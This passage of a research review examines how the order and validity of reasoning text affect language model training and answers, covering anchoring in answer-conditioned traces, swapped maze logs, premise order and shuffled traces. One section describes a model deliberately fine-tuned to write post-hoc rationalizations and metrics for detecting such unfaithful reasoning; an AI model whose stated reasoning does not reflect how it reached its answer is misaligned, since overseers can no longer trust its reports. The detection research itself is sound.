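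The method also found a known trick for multiplication, writing the product from its last digit to its first. The last digit of 47 × 36 = 1692 depends only on 7 × 6, but the first digit depends on all the carries. For numbers of up to five digits, the search started from random orders and found the reversed one, which raised accuracy from 72.9% to 100%. For numbers of up to ten digits, the search needed a more structured start, and the reversed order raised accuracy from 9.7% to 98.2%. Bachmann and Nagarajan found the same pattern in three-digit addition. Their small transformer learned fastest with reversed digits, next fastest with teacherless training, and slowest with the ordinary format. They suspect a cheat here too, since the leading digits of a sum give some information about the later ones, but they could not identify it precisely.

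A text in derivation order can still be very hard to learn from, depending on how the writer interleaves its parts. Sato and colleagues tested systems of four variables that affect each other over time, using four orders in which each value came after everything it depended on. In one system, two of the orders gave 100% accuracy and the other two gave 0%. In another, accuracy ranged from 1.4% to 64.5%. No order was best for every system.

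### Learning more than the next token needs

The path-star results might suggest that next-token training teaches a model only what it needs for the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why it often teaches more. They divide the gradient into three parts according to how it affects the information a network holds at a given position:

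- Direct learning comes from the loss on the very next token.
- Pre-caching comes from the losses on later tokens. Later positions can attend to this one, so training can make it store information that only they need.
- Circuit sharing comes from using the same weights everywhere. If a calculation helps at one position, the network may also carry it out at positions where it has no immediate use.

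They tested this on the board game Othello, with a network that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Many squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. A probe could still read the state of these squares from the network's activations, though less accurately than the state of the squares that mattered. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both helped the network represent the irrelevant squares, while direct learning had no clear effect.

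Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured how much pre-caching contributes by blocking the gradient from later tokens, a method they introduced in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* and called myopic training. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.40 with myopic training and 3.28 with ordinary training. The myopic model could still attend to earlier positions, and the information those positions held for their own predictions, which they call breadcrumbs, was nearly as useful for later predictions. Pre-caching mattered more in the larger models they tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters.

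Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, where the loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. The two studies used different data and model sizes, so this doesn't settle how much pre-caching ordinary text requires. Even the myopic story models learned parts of speech and simple grammar about as well as the ordinarily trained ones.

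This kind of preparation is not necessarily planning. Rofin and colleagues removed individual features from Gemma 2, Google's open 2-billion-parameter model, and compared the effects on the next token and on later ones. The features that mattered most for later tokens often concerned code and other formal text, and were less useful than other features for predicting the next few tokens in advance. A probe that can read an upcoming word from a model's activations may therefore be detecting breadcrumbs, which are features the model computes for the next token that also happen to help predict later ones.

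Pre-caching doesn't prevent the failure on the path-star task, because a model learns to pre-cache from the loss on later tokens. Once the model can look up the later nodes, the loss on them is close to zero and provides almost no training signal to prepare for them. Training encourages a model to work ahead only while the later text is hard to predict without that work.

### When models learn the derivation

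In a tree that branches at every node, knowing one node of the path doesn't reveal the next, so the later text stays hard to predict. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* compares such trees with path-star graphs that have two arms of five nodes. With ordinary training, accuracy on the path-star graphs stayed at 50% however much data the model had, but accuracy on the trees improved with more data and with larger models.

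Predicting two tokens at a time worked better still. It gave 100% accuracy on the path-star graphs with 500,000 examples, and it usually beat ordinary training on the trees too, where there was no cheat to remove. The paper explains the advantage with a proof for a simplified two-layer transformer and arms of three nodes. In that case the second token is the goal, so predicting it teaches the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then learn to find the node that leads there. Ordinary training mixes the signals for the two layers, which makes this harder to learn. On the satisfiability puzzles, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time.

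A model can also learn the right choice if it represents the problem better. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), networks memorised the edges of one very large path-star graph instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. After also learning the full paths to some end nodes, the networks could write the paths to others, even though later nodes were still as easy to look up. For large graphs, the training had to include each edge in both directions because of the reversal curse.

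Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute this success to the vectors that the networks learned for the nodes. The vectors reflected how far apart two nodes were in the whole graph, even if they had never appeared together in training. The networks could therefore choose an arm by comparing vectors instead of deriving the path step by step through a chain of look-ups, and this gave the right answer even for paths they had not seen.

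The evidence is less direct for worked answers in ordinary mathematics. In *Soft Teacher Forcing*, Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) blended each correct token in the input with the model's own prediction of that token. This raised the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 44.7% to 49.3%, and six other models also improved. Exact earlier steps may make later ones too easy to predict, which would explain the gain. But the experiment did not test for shortcuts, and the blending may instead have prepared the models for their own mistakes.

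Writing out the search had a far larger effect. When Xu and colleagues trained models to trace the path back from the goal before answering, the models learned to solve graphs that needed 20 steps after only 20 training updates. In this trace, the model can find each new node with one look-up from the node just written, so the easiest source for predicting the next token is also the text it is derived from.

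## Training on reasoning text that did not produce the answer

Much of the reasoning that developers use for training was written to fit an answer already known, unlike a written-out search, which leads to its answer. A person or a model started with an answer from an answer key or another model's response, then wrote the reasoning. The result can look exactly like reasoning that led to the answer.

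Reasoning text that did not produce the answer arises in three ways. Some training examples give the answer and then an explanation, in the order the writer came up with them. In others, a model sees a question with its answer and writes reasoning that leads up to the answer. Developers then put this reasoning before the answer, even though it was derived from the answer. Researchers also deliberately pair a problem and its correct answer with reasoning from a different problem, so that neither the reasoning nor the answer produced the other.

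### Explanations placed after the answer

Developers often train a small model, the student, on text from a larger one, the teacher. This is called distillation. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested where in this text an explanation should go. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model multiple-choice questions together with the correct choices and had it explain each choice. They then fine-tuned three students, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma 2B, to give the label (the correct choice) alone, after the explanation or before it. These are average accuracies over the three students:

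| Training text | CommonsenseQA (5 choices) | OpenBookQA (4 choices) | QuaRel (2 choices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 66.5% | 58.4% | 69.8% |
| Explanation, then label | 69.5% | 66.4% | 73.7% |
| Label, then explanation | 72.0% | 70.6% | 76.9% |
| Shuffled explanation, then label | 26.6% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
| Label, then shuffled explanation | 71.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| Label, then 15 key tokens | 73.3% | 71.5% | 77.7% |

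Putting the explanation after the label worked better for every student on every dataset. A student trained this way can stop after giving its answer, without writing any reasoning, so the explanation must help during training. One possible mechanism is the circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues describe, in which learning to predict the explanation improves weights that the model also uses to choose the label. Wadhwa and colleagues don't settle on a mechanism, but they found that GPT-2 assigned high probability to the right label in earlier layers when it had trained on explanations, especially ones that followed the label.

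They then damaged the explanations to see which properties mattered. Shuffling an explanation's tokens hardly affected students trained with it after the label, but accuracy collapsed when the shuffled text came first. Masking random tokens had a similar effect. When the explanation came first, accuracy fell quickly once 40% of its tokens were masked, and at 60% it was lower than with no explanation. Explanations placed after the label still helped somewhat until more than 60% of their tokens were masked, after which accuracy matched label-only training.

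Students trained on shuffled text scored only 32.9% on QuaRel, where guessing would score 50%, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer at all. In the masking test, students trained on heavily masked explanations often wrote mask markers until they reached the length limit. Part of the collapse therefore comes from students that learned to write nonsense and didn't get from it to a usable answer. The test can't separate this effect from any dependence of the label on the reasoning, so the collapse is not clear evidence that students reason their way to the label when the explanation comes first.

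The explanations averaged 36 tokens. Training student models on only the 15 tokens that most influenced a model's choice of label helped about as much as training on the whole explanation, even when those tokens were in random order. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, the tokens included "strength", "throw" and "faster". Words that people picked out as important helped less, and words that were only similar in meaning to the label didn't help. The students apparently learned from the vocabulary connecting the question to its answer and did not need the steps of an argument.

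These are commonsense questions, which a model can often answer without several steps of reasoning. The benefit also disappears on some tasks. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared the same arrangements on Chinese language tasks such as reading comprehension and topic classification. Explanations after the label again produced better results than explanations before it, but training on labels alone produced the best results. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 88.5% with labels alone, 84.4% with explanations after the label and 80.0% with explanations before it. With 32 billion parameters, the scores were closer, at 91.4%, 89.9% and 87.0% respectively.

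Shi and colleagues suspect that long explanations account for most of the loss, so the model gets too little training on the label. When they computed the label and explanation losses separately and weighted them equally, accuracy rose slightly above that of label-only training, to 88.8% and 91.8%. So how much an explanation helps depends partly on how heavily its loss is weighted relative to the answer's.

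### Reasoning generated from a given answer

Trusted answers are much easier to find than good reasoning, so developers often have a model write the missing reasoning. Suppose the task is to factor 8,633 into primes, and the model is given the answer, 89 × 97. Its trace may start with "Let's try dividing by 89". The division is correct and the conclusion follows, but someone without the answer would probably have tried some of the 23 smaller primes first. A student model trained on this trace has to predict "89" from the question alone. Over many such examples, it may learn to state a first guess confidently without learning to search.

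Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, call a trace's dependence on the known answer anchoring, and measure it in three ways. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the trace, with rare words counting for more and words from the question left out. Trajectory anchoring is the amount by which seeing the answer reduces a model's uncertainty about the next token of the trace. For a question Q, an answer A and a trace R, it is the average over positions t of

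H(next token | Q, R up to t) − H(next token | Q, A, R up to t),

where H is entropy. In the factoring example, the difference is large just before "89" because the answer tells the model which prime comes next. In practice they calculate it at five points in each trace.

Probabilistic anchoring runs in the other direction and measures how much the trace helps a model predict the answer. Let ℓ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The measure is

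[ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / −ℓ(A | Q),

which is 0 if the trace does not help and 1 if it makes the answer certain. A high score is harder to interpret than high trajectory anchoring, because a sound derivation should also make its answer easier to predict.

Peng and colleagues collected people's requests to chatbots, together with good responses, and had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write the missing reasoning. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the words the traces shared with the answer but increased trajectory anchoring. They compare this to psychology experiments in which people told not to think of a white bear thought of it more. Their explanation is that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid writing it. This is speculative, and the increase was much smaller on an 8-billion-parameter model.

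Their own remedy has two stages. The teacher model first writes a skeleton, which is a list of steps. Each step has a tag, such as "plan", "inference" or "backtrack", and a short description that leaves out results, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The teacher then writes the full trace from the skeleton. It can see the answer in both stages, but the skeleton gives it something else to follow. In a further version, they fine-tune the teacher to use this format reliably.

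The table gives trajectory anchoring for the 4-billion-parameter model's traces. The last two columns give the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on traces that a 235-billion-parameter model wrote in the same ways. ArenaHard contains open-ended requests, and AIME contains competition mathematics problems.

| How the teacher wrote the trace | Trajectory anchoring | Student on ArenaHard | Student on AIME 2025 |
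|---|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the answer | 0.02 | – | – |
| From the answer, no special instructions | 0.32 | 50.8 | 33.3 |
| From the answer, told not to reveal it | 0.35 | 51.5 | 35.0 |
| From the answer, with a skeleton | 0.23 | 56.3 | 40.0 |
| From the answer, with a fine-tuned skeleton teacher | – | 59.5 | 44.2 |

The skeleton reduced all three kinds of anchoring and improved the students, but trajectory anchoring was still about ten times as high as in traces written without access to the answer.

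The student scored 70.0 on AIME before any of this training, so training on ordinary reverse-generated traces cut its score by more than half. Peng and colleagues conclude that such traces teach a confident, linear style that fails on unfamiliar problems. They also point out that the training requests contained little mathematics at that level, which could lower the score whichever direction the reasoning was written in. In a smaller comparison on ArenaHard, students trained on ordinary reverse-generated traces scored 44.0, slightly below the 45.2 scored by students trained on traces that a strong model wrote without being given the answer. Without a similar comparison on AIME, it isn't clear how much of the drop there comes from writing the reasoning backwards.

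### A model trained to explain an answer in its prompt

If training on such text can produce models whose reasoning is post-hoc rationalization, developers need a way to detect it. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, deliberately built a model with this fault to test detection methods on a known case. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B Think, an open reasoning model, on three kinds of puzzle: making a string of bits alternate with as few swaps as possible, counting business days between dates, and finding the largest connected region in a grid. For the "post-hoc" model, each prompt gave the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to justify it. They trained a normal model on the same correct reasoning traces for comparison.

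Their necessity metric asks how much less likely the model's answer becomes when it has to answer without reasoning. If p is the probability of the answer after the trace and q its probability with no trace, then

necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q).

If removing the trace lowers the answer's probability from 90% to 20%, necessity is 0.88. If the probability stays at 90%, necessity is 0. As fine-tuning went on, the post-hoc model's necessity fell relative to the normal model's on all three puzzles, so in that sense the metric detected the fault.

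However, this was an easy test because Liu and colleagues left the correct answer in the prompt when they removed the post-hoc model's reasoning. Any model that can copy a number from its prompt would give the same answer with or without a trace, whether or not fine-tuning had changed how it reasons. The result therefore shows that the metric detects when an answer is available elsewhere in the text, but not that it would detect a model that settles on an answer internally and then writes reasoning to support it, which is the case that matters for interpreting ordinary traces. The setup also doesn't prove that the model ignores its trace, since the trace and the prompt lead to the same answer and the model could be reading it from either.

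Liu and colleagues trained another model on traces from the wrong kind of puzzle. For instance, it wrote about calendar dates before answering a question about bits. To detect this mismatch, they replaced the trace with unrelated text and checked whether the answer became less likely. The metric distinguished this model from the normal one, but it was hard to train the mismatched model without losing accuracy.

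### Traces taken from other problems

Small networks can learn to solve mazes from mismatched reasoning traces without losing accuracy. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained a 380-million-parameter transformer from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. In the training text, a log of the search algorithm A* came before each path. A* keeps a list of cells it has reached and repeatedly explores the one with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps to the goal. The log records every cell that A* adds to the list or finishes with, so a program can check whether a log the network writes is a valid search of the maze in the prompt.

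For the swapped condition, they shuffled the logs among the training mazes and left each correct path where it was. The log then described a search through a different maze, with a different start and goal. They later repeated the experiment by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a pretrained model, on logs in plain English. This table gives the share of correct paths. Every model trained on one type of maze, generated by Wilson's algorithm, which has no loops:

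| Model | Text before the path in training | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Caves with loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, from scratch | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Small, from scratch | Correct log | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Small, from scratch | Swapped log | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | Correct log | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
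| Qwen3 8B | Swapped log | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The small network did about as well with swapped logs as with correct ones, and far better than with none, although it never wrote a valid log after training on swapped ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained it on cave-like mazes instead, 89.1% of its paths on that type of maze were correct with swapped logs, compared with 56.2% with correct logs.

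The network trained on correct logs did not always take its path from the log either. In 8% of its responses across all the test mazes, the log followed the rules of A* but led to a different path from the one the network gave. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct paths, could make valid logs less common among responses with correct paths. For the network trained on correct logs of cave-like mazes, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of correct paths that came with a valid log from 81.1% to 43.4%.

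Accuracy was lower when some of the logs were swapped than when none or all of them were. With 50,000 training mazes, it fell to 64.7% with a quarter of the logs swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. With every log swapped, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on correct logs alone. The share of correct paths that had a valid log kept falling, from 84.9% with a quarter of the logs swapped to 81.2% with half, 30.3% with three quarters and zero with all. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness in training the network.

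The easiest-source hypothesis suggests why. If every log is correct, the network can read the path off the log. If every log is wrong, the log doesn't help predict the path, so the network has to learn to find it from the maze. In a mixture, the log is right often enough that the network learns to use it, which leads to wrong paths when the log is wrong. The hypothesis doesn't explain why training with swapped logs works so much better than training with none, since in both cases the network has to find the path from the maze. The logs may help because they give the network many more positions to compute at before it answers, or because learning to predict them teaches it how mazes work. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

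For small networks trained from scratch, then, a trace can improve answers without being a derivation of them, but this depends on the task. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter network from scratch on artificial grade-school mathematics problems with swapped traces. It answered 82% of problems correctly, mostly short ones. It solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen, where a network trained on correct traces solved 98.8%. On problems longer than any in training, it scored about 17%, barely better than always answering zero. A network can apparently do a short calculation internally while writing something irrelevant, but for a long one it needs to write down relevant intermediate results.

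Traces still don't have to be valid to be useful. When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled about a tenth of the text in the training traces, the network was as accurate as one trained on clean traces, even on problems longer than those in training. Yet none of the traces it generated passed the researchers' checks. With 30% of the text scrambled, accuracy on fifteen-operation problems fell to 74.9%.

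Training only on valid traces did not prevent invalid ones either. On the longest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. In more than half of these, the format and arithmetic were right but a step used the wrong quantities. The checker rejects a step that adds the wrong quantity, even if that quantity has the same value as the right one, because it predicts the result but is not one of its parents.

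The maze results may not carry over to large models. Qwen3 8B scored slightly lower when fine-tuned with swapped logs than with no logs on the first two types of maze, and much lower on caves. Correct logs, however, raised its accuracy on mazes with long corridors by 21 points. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with their main ones because swapped logs greatly improved on the base model, which found about 1% of the paths. But fine-tuning on paths alone brought the same improvement, possibly because the model could already solve mazes and only had to learn the answer format.

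A small network trained from scratch also learns how to use traces only from its training set, and in the swapped condition no trace in that set helps with the problem it is paired with. A large pretrained model was trained on a lot of text in which earlier steps help predict later ones, and it may keep using earlier steps after fine-tuning. Its traces are also usually about the problem it is solving, even when they contain mistakes.

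Experiments with flawed traces on larger models mostly use this milder kind of error. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) used 48,000 traces written by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, of which 25,778 ended in a wrong answer. Fine-tuning on only the wrong traces produced 94.7% of the improvement in mathematics that the correct ones did. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written traces with wrong answers can be better training text than correct solutions by people, perhaps because they are closer to what the model being trained would write. Both papers' traces were attempts at the right problem, and a trace with one mistake can contain many correct steps. These experiments show that a model can learn from reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, which is a much weaker result than learning from reasoning about a different problem.

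## Reordering tests on trained models

A model's answer can depend on the order of the premises it is given, even though what logically follows from them does not. Researchers have tested this by reordering the text that trained models read, and two of their findings seem to conflict. Reordering the premises of a logic problem made several models much less accurate, but shuffling the lines of a finished reasoning trace hardly changed the mathematical answers that models drew from it.

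### Premises in a different order

In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave four models facts and rules with nonsense words, such as "Alice is duve" and "If fum, then wozz", and asked them to prove a conclusion, such as "Alice is wozz". Every conclusion was provable, and a proof counted as correct only if every step was valid. The proofs needed between 4 and 12 rules, with 200 problems of each length.

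In forward order, the rules appear in the order the proof uses them, so a model can write the proof while reading down the list. Backward order is the reverse. For the orders in between, Chen and colleagues used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of rules in forward order minus the share reversed. The shuffled scores below are averages over orders with τ equal to 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

| Rules in the proof | GPT-4-turbo, forward | GPT-4-turbo, backward | GPT-4-turbo, shuffled | Gemini 1.0 Pro, forward | Gemini 1.0 Pro, backward | Gemini 1.0 Pro, shuffled |
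|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 93.0% | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| 8 | 99.0% | 95.5% | 93.5% | 50.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 92.5% | 87.3% | 34.0% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 12 | 96.5% | 84.0% | 80.8% | 16.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Order made little difference to PaLM 2-L, the stronger model, until the proofs became long, but it hurt GPT-3.5-turbo even on short proofs. On problems with 12 rules, PaLM 2-L scored 88.0% in forward order and 57.5% in backward order. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 30.0% in forward order and 2.0% or less in every other order. Both models are now several generations old.

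The most common error was to use a fact that the model had not proved. The models tended to apply the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule needed an unproved fact, they sometimes stated it anyway. With 12 rules, PaLM 2-L made this error in 8.5% of its attempts in forward order and 30.0% in backward order. Applying the next listed rule is a shortcut that always works in forward order, so a high score there doesn't show that a model chooses rules by checking what it has already proved.

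The second-best order differed between models. GPT-4-turbo usually did better with backward order than with shuffled rules, perhaps because it could start at the conclusion and work back. PaLM 2-L usually did worst with backward order. Adding irrelevant rules made the problems harder. With 12 relevant rules and 10 irrelevant ones, GPT-4-turbo scored 57.5% in forward order, 46.5% in backward order and 40.0% on shuffled rules. Moving the block of relevant rules to the beginning, middle or end of the prompt changed PaLM 2-L's accuracy by at most 3.5 points, so the effect came from the order of the rules relative to each other.

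Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in 220 school mathematics problems. In one reordered problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, spends half of the remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The text mentions only afterwards that he lost 10 bills on the way home. The correct answer is 240 bills, because he lost the 10 bills before spending half of the rest. All four models got this wrong, and the wrong answer printed in the paper subtracts the 10 bills at the end, which gives 290. Reordering lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 85.0% for GPT-4-turbo and from 67.3% to 51.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. These drops probably overstate the effect of an arbitrary reordering, because the researchers first searched for orders that made a model fail and then rewrote the problems by hand.

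### Tests on later models

Shuffling can also help. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) reports that putting the arguments in a puzzle in random order lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by about 16 points on a 100-point scale but raised GPT-4o's by about 8. GPT-4o worked through the statements from top to bottom in both versions, which happened to lead to the right answer in the shuffled example that the paper examines. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises made most of the tested models less likely to commit fallacies common in people.

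Models that write long reasoning traces are still sensitive to order. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of "either P or Q" statements and asked whether all the statements could be true together. They presented the statements either in random order or in the order their program generated them, which keeps related statements together. The order significantly changed the accuracy of four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B, on every family of problems. On one family, shuffling improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that runs of related statements led the models to commit too early to a wrong picture of the problem.

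One change of order, moving the single statement that linked two otherwise separate halves of a problem, had no significant effect. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest this is because models often begin by restating the problem as an unordered set of constraints. A model that does this in its trace has a chance to undo an unhelpful order before it starts to solve the problem.

A newer study, *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026), gave models premises such as "Amy is in front of Bob", describing lines of up to 1,024 people, and asked whether one person was in front of another. Reshuffling the premises changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, but rewriting them in the form "Bob is behind Amy" lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.

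The 1.4-point difference is weak evidence about the effect of premise order, however, because the premises were already in random order before the reshuffling. Average accuracy should be about the same for two random orders even if a model is very sensitive to order. The questions also always concern the two people at the ends of the line. Each of them is mentioned in only one premise, and a model can answer from either of those premises without following the chain.

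Jiang and Zhai's comparison of reasoning effort is more informative because it checks whether a model gives the same answer to two versions of a problem that differ in both order and wording. GPT-5.4 did so for 79.2% of problems without reasoning first, 96.0% at low effort and 99.4% at high effort. In a separate test with 2,048 people, which also presented the premises differently, agreement at high effort was only 67.0%. Reasoning therefore removed nearly all of the sensitivity to order and wording, but only up to a certain problem size. Neither this study nor Es-sebbani and colleagues' study repeats the 2024 comparison, in which the forward order was the order of the proof.

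A model that gives the right answer in every order may ignore the order, or it may register the order and cope with it. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, looked inside 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The problems listed rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 among irrelevant ones and asked for G(F(3)). Each of 100 problems appeared in the same 50 orders. Tao averaged a model's activations over each prompt and calculated

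variation between the average activations for different orders ÷ variation between problems in the same order.

A high ratio means the activations clearly distinguish one order from another. More accurate models tended to have higher ratios, with rank correlations of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three versions of the task, though the 0.62 correlation was no longer statistically significant after Tao controlled for model size. This is only a correlation, and the ratio may reflect superficial differences in position. Still, it is a reason not to infer that a model treats its premises as an unordered set just because its answers are stable.

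### Shuffling a finished reasoning trace

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, a study from May 2026, shuffled the models' reasoning instead of the problem. OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1-671B first wrote reasoning traces for three benchmarks: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), CodeElo (programming) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science, with four choices per question). The researchers then altered the traces and gave each model its own to read.

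To stop the models from solving the problems again, the researchers ended the prompt with words such as "Thus, the answer is", which forced an immediate answer. This was necessary because, without a trace, DeepSeek solved 46.3% of the AIME problems when it could write freely and none when it had to answer immediately. A correct forced answer on AIME therefore depends almost entirely on what is in the trace.

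The researchers shuffled the traces in three main ways: by line, by word across the whole trace, and by token.

| Benchmark and model | Original trace | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled | Tokens shuffled | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, OLMo | 78.0% | 78.0% | 77.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME, GPT-OSS | 91.3% | 90.9% | 62.2% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| AIME, DeepSeek | 88.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
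| CodeElo, OLMo | 55.9% | 46.3% | 0.3% | 12.8% | 7.6% |
| CodeElo, GPT-OSS | 50.3% | 43.4% | 31.1% | 27.5% | 21.8% |
| CodeElo, DeepSeek | 63.5% | 61.0% | 27.2% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| GPQA, OLMo | 58.1% | 55.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| GPQA, GPT-OSS | 71.2% | 71.2% | 55.6% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| GPQA, DeepSeek | 78.8% | 78.8% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 47.0% |

Shuffling lines lowered accuracy on CodeElo by 9.6 percentage points for OLMo, 6.9 for GPT-OSS and 2.5 for DeepSeek, and on GPQA by 2.5 points for OLMo. The standard error of each CodeElo score is up to 2.5 points, so DeepSeek's loss could be chance, but OLMo's almost certainly isn't. The paper's abstract puts the loss from shuffling at less than 0.5 points, and the introduction extends this claim to all models and all three domains, but it holds only for AIME and for the other two models on GPQA.

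On AIME, OLMo and DeepSeek answered as well as before when every word of a long trace was moved to a random place, which leaves no argument intact. Replacing the words with randomly drawn ones reduced accuracy to between 0% and 3.3%, so the models need the trace's own words and numbers. Shuffling tokens reduced accuracy much more than shuffling words, possibly because it can run pieces of words and numbers together.

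One trace printed in the paper suggests that the models are using repeated statements of the answer. The problem asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which the number written "17" divides the number written "97". These numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, which add up to 70. The trace states this result seven times, mostly on short lines such as "Thus answer 70." Shuffling the lines leaves all seven statements intact.

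A program, by contrast, rarely fits on one line. If a trace contains a draft of the program, shuffling puts lines that must run in order out of sequence, which probably explains the larger losses on CodeElo. A version of OLMo without instruction tuning showed the same pattern. With shuffled lines, its AIME accuracy barely changed (78.3% to 78.7%), but its CodeElo accuracy fell from 53.2% to 37.9%. The tolerance for shuffled mathematics therefore does not come from fine-tuning on reasoning.

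### Hiding the answer and adding false ones

If models simply copy the answer from a trace, hiding it should make them fail. The researchers tested this on AIME with GPT-OSS by replacing every occurrence of the correct answer with a black square. They combined this with masking the prose (every letter of the alphabet), removing the question and shuffling the lines:

| What GPT-OSS could not see | Lines in order | Lines shuffled |
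|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Answer | 73.3% | 71.3% |
| Prose | 96.0% | 90.6% |
| Prose and answer | 68.1% | 51.8% |
| Question | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Question and answer | 63.7% | 65.7% |
| Question and prose | 92.8% | 54.0% |
| Question, prose and answer | 18.8% | 3.6% |

Hiding the answer lowered accuracy by 18 points, so in many cases the model needed a written copy of it. But the model still answered 73.3% of the problems correctly, compared with 4.0% without a trace. It must have got those answers from the rest of the trace, so it does not rely only on copying a stated answer.

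This doesn't show that the model reconstructed the derivation. In the example above, hiding 70 leaves "21+49 =" visible, so the model can recover the answer with one addition. The test also doesn't show what the model does with an intact trace. It may copy the answer whenever it can and calculate only when the copy is missing, much as Wu and colleagues' network used a shortcut on some programs and followed the chain on others.

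The prose seems to provide some of the information that line order would otherwise provide. With the words in place, the role of a line such as "the required sum is 21+49" is clear wherever it appears. Without them, the model may have to judge from a number's position whether it is a result or an intermediate calculation. This would explain why shuffling lowered the score by only 2.0 points when the answer alone was hidden, which is within the margin of error, but by 16.3 points when the prose was hidden too. The largest drop, from 92.8% to 54.0%, occurred when the answer was visible but the question and prose were hidden. There, the model may have relied on the answer being near the end. A related test that deleted the letters instead of masking them, and also deleted the answer, gave 58.7% with lines in order and 46.7% with lines shuffled.

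The researchers also added a false answer, "Thus answer: 123.", up to three times as often as the true answer. With the lines in order, accuracy stayed at 91.3%. A model that picked the most frequent candidate would have chosen 123 in most cases, so this is good evidence against copying by frequency. The researchers conclude that the numerical relations in a trace lead the model to the right answer and suppress false ones, though they call this explanation speculative.

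A model could also pass the test by copying more carefully. The number 123 was the same for every problem and no calculation in the trace produced it, so a model could ignore it and copy the number that the calculations lead to. A plausible wrong result, such as 28 + 56 = 84 in the example, would be harder to ignore. Position may have helped as well, because with shuffled lines, accuracy fell from 90.9% without false answers to 86.3% when they were three times as frequent as the true answer. This 4.6-point drop is suggestive but not far outside the margin of error.

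### Working out a result and reading it off

The two main findings are compatible if order matters while a model is working out a result but matters little once the result is written. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) draws a similar distinction between producing reasoning and understanding it. Producing it requires reaching the intermediate steps before the conclusion, but readers often prefer to see the conclusion first. The paper's method uses GPT-4o to move each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning for it, with the aim of keeping traces understandable to people while making it hard for other models to learn from them.

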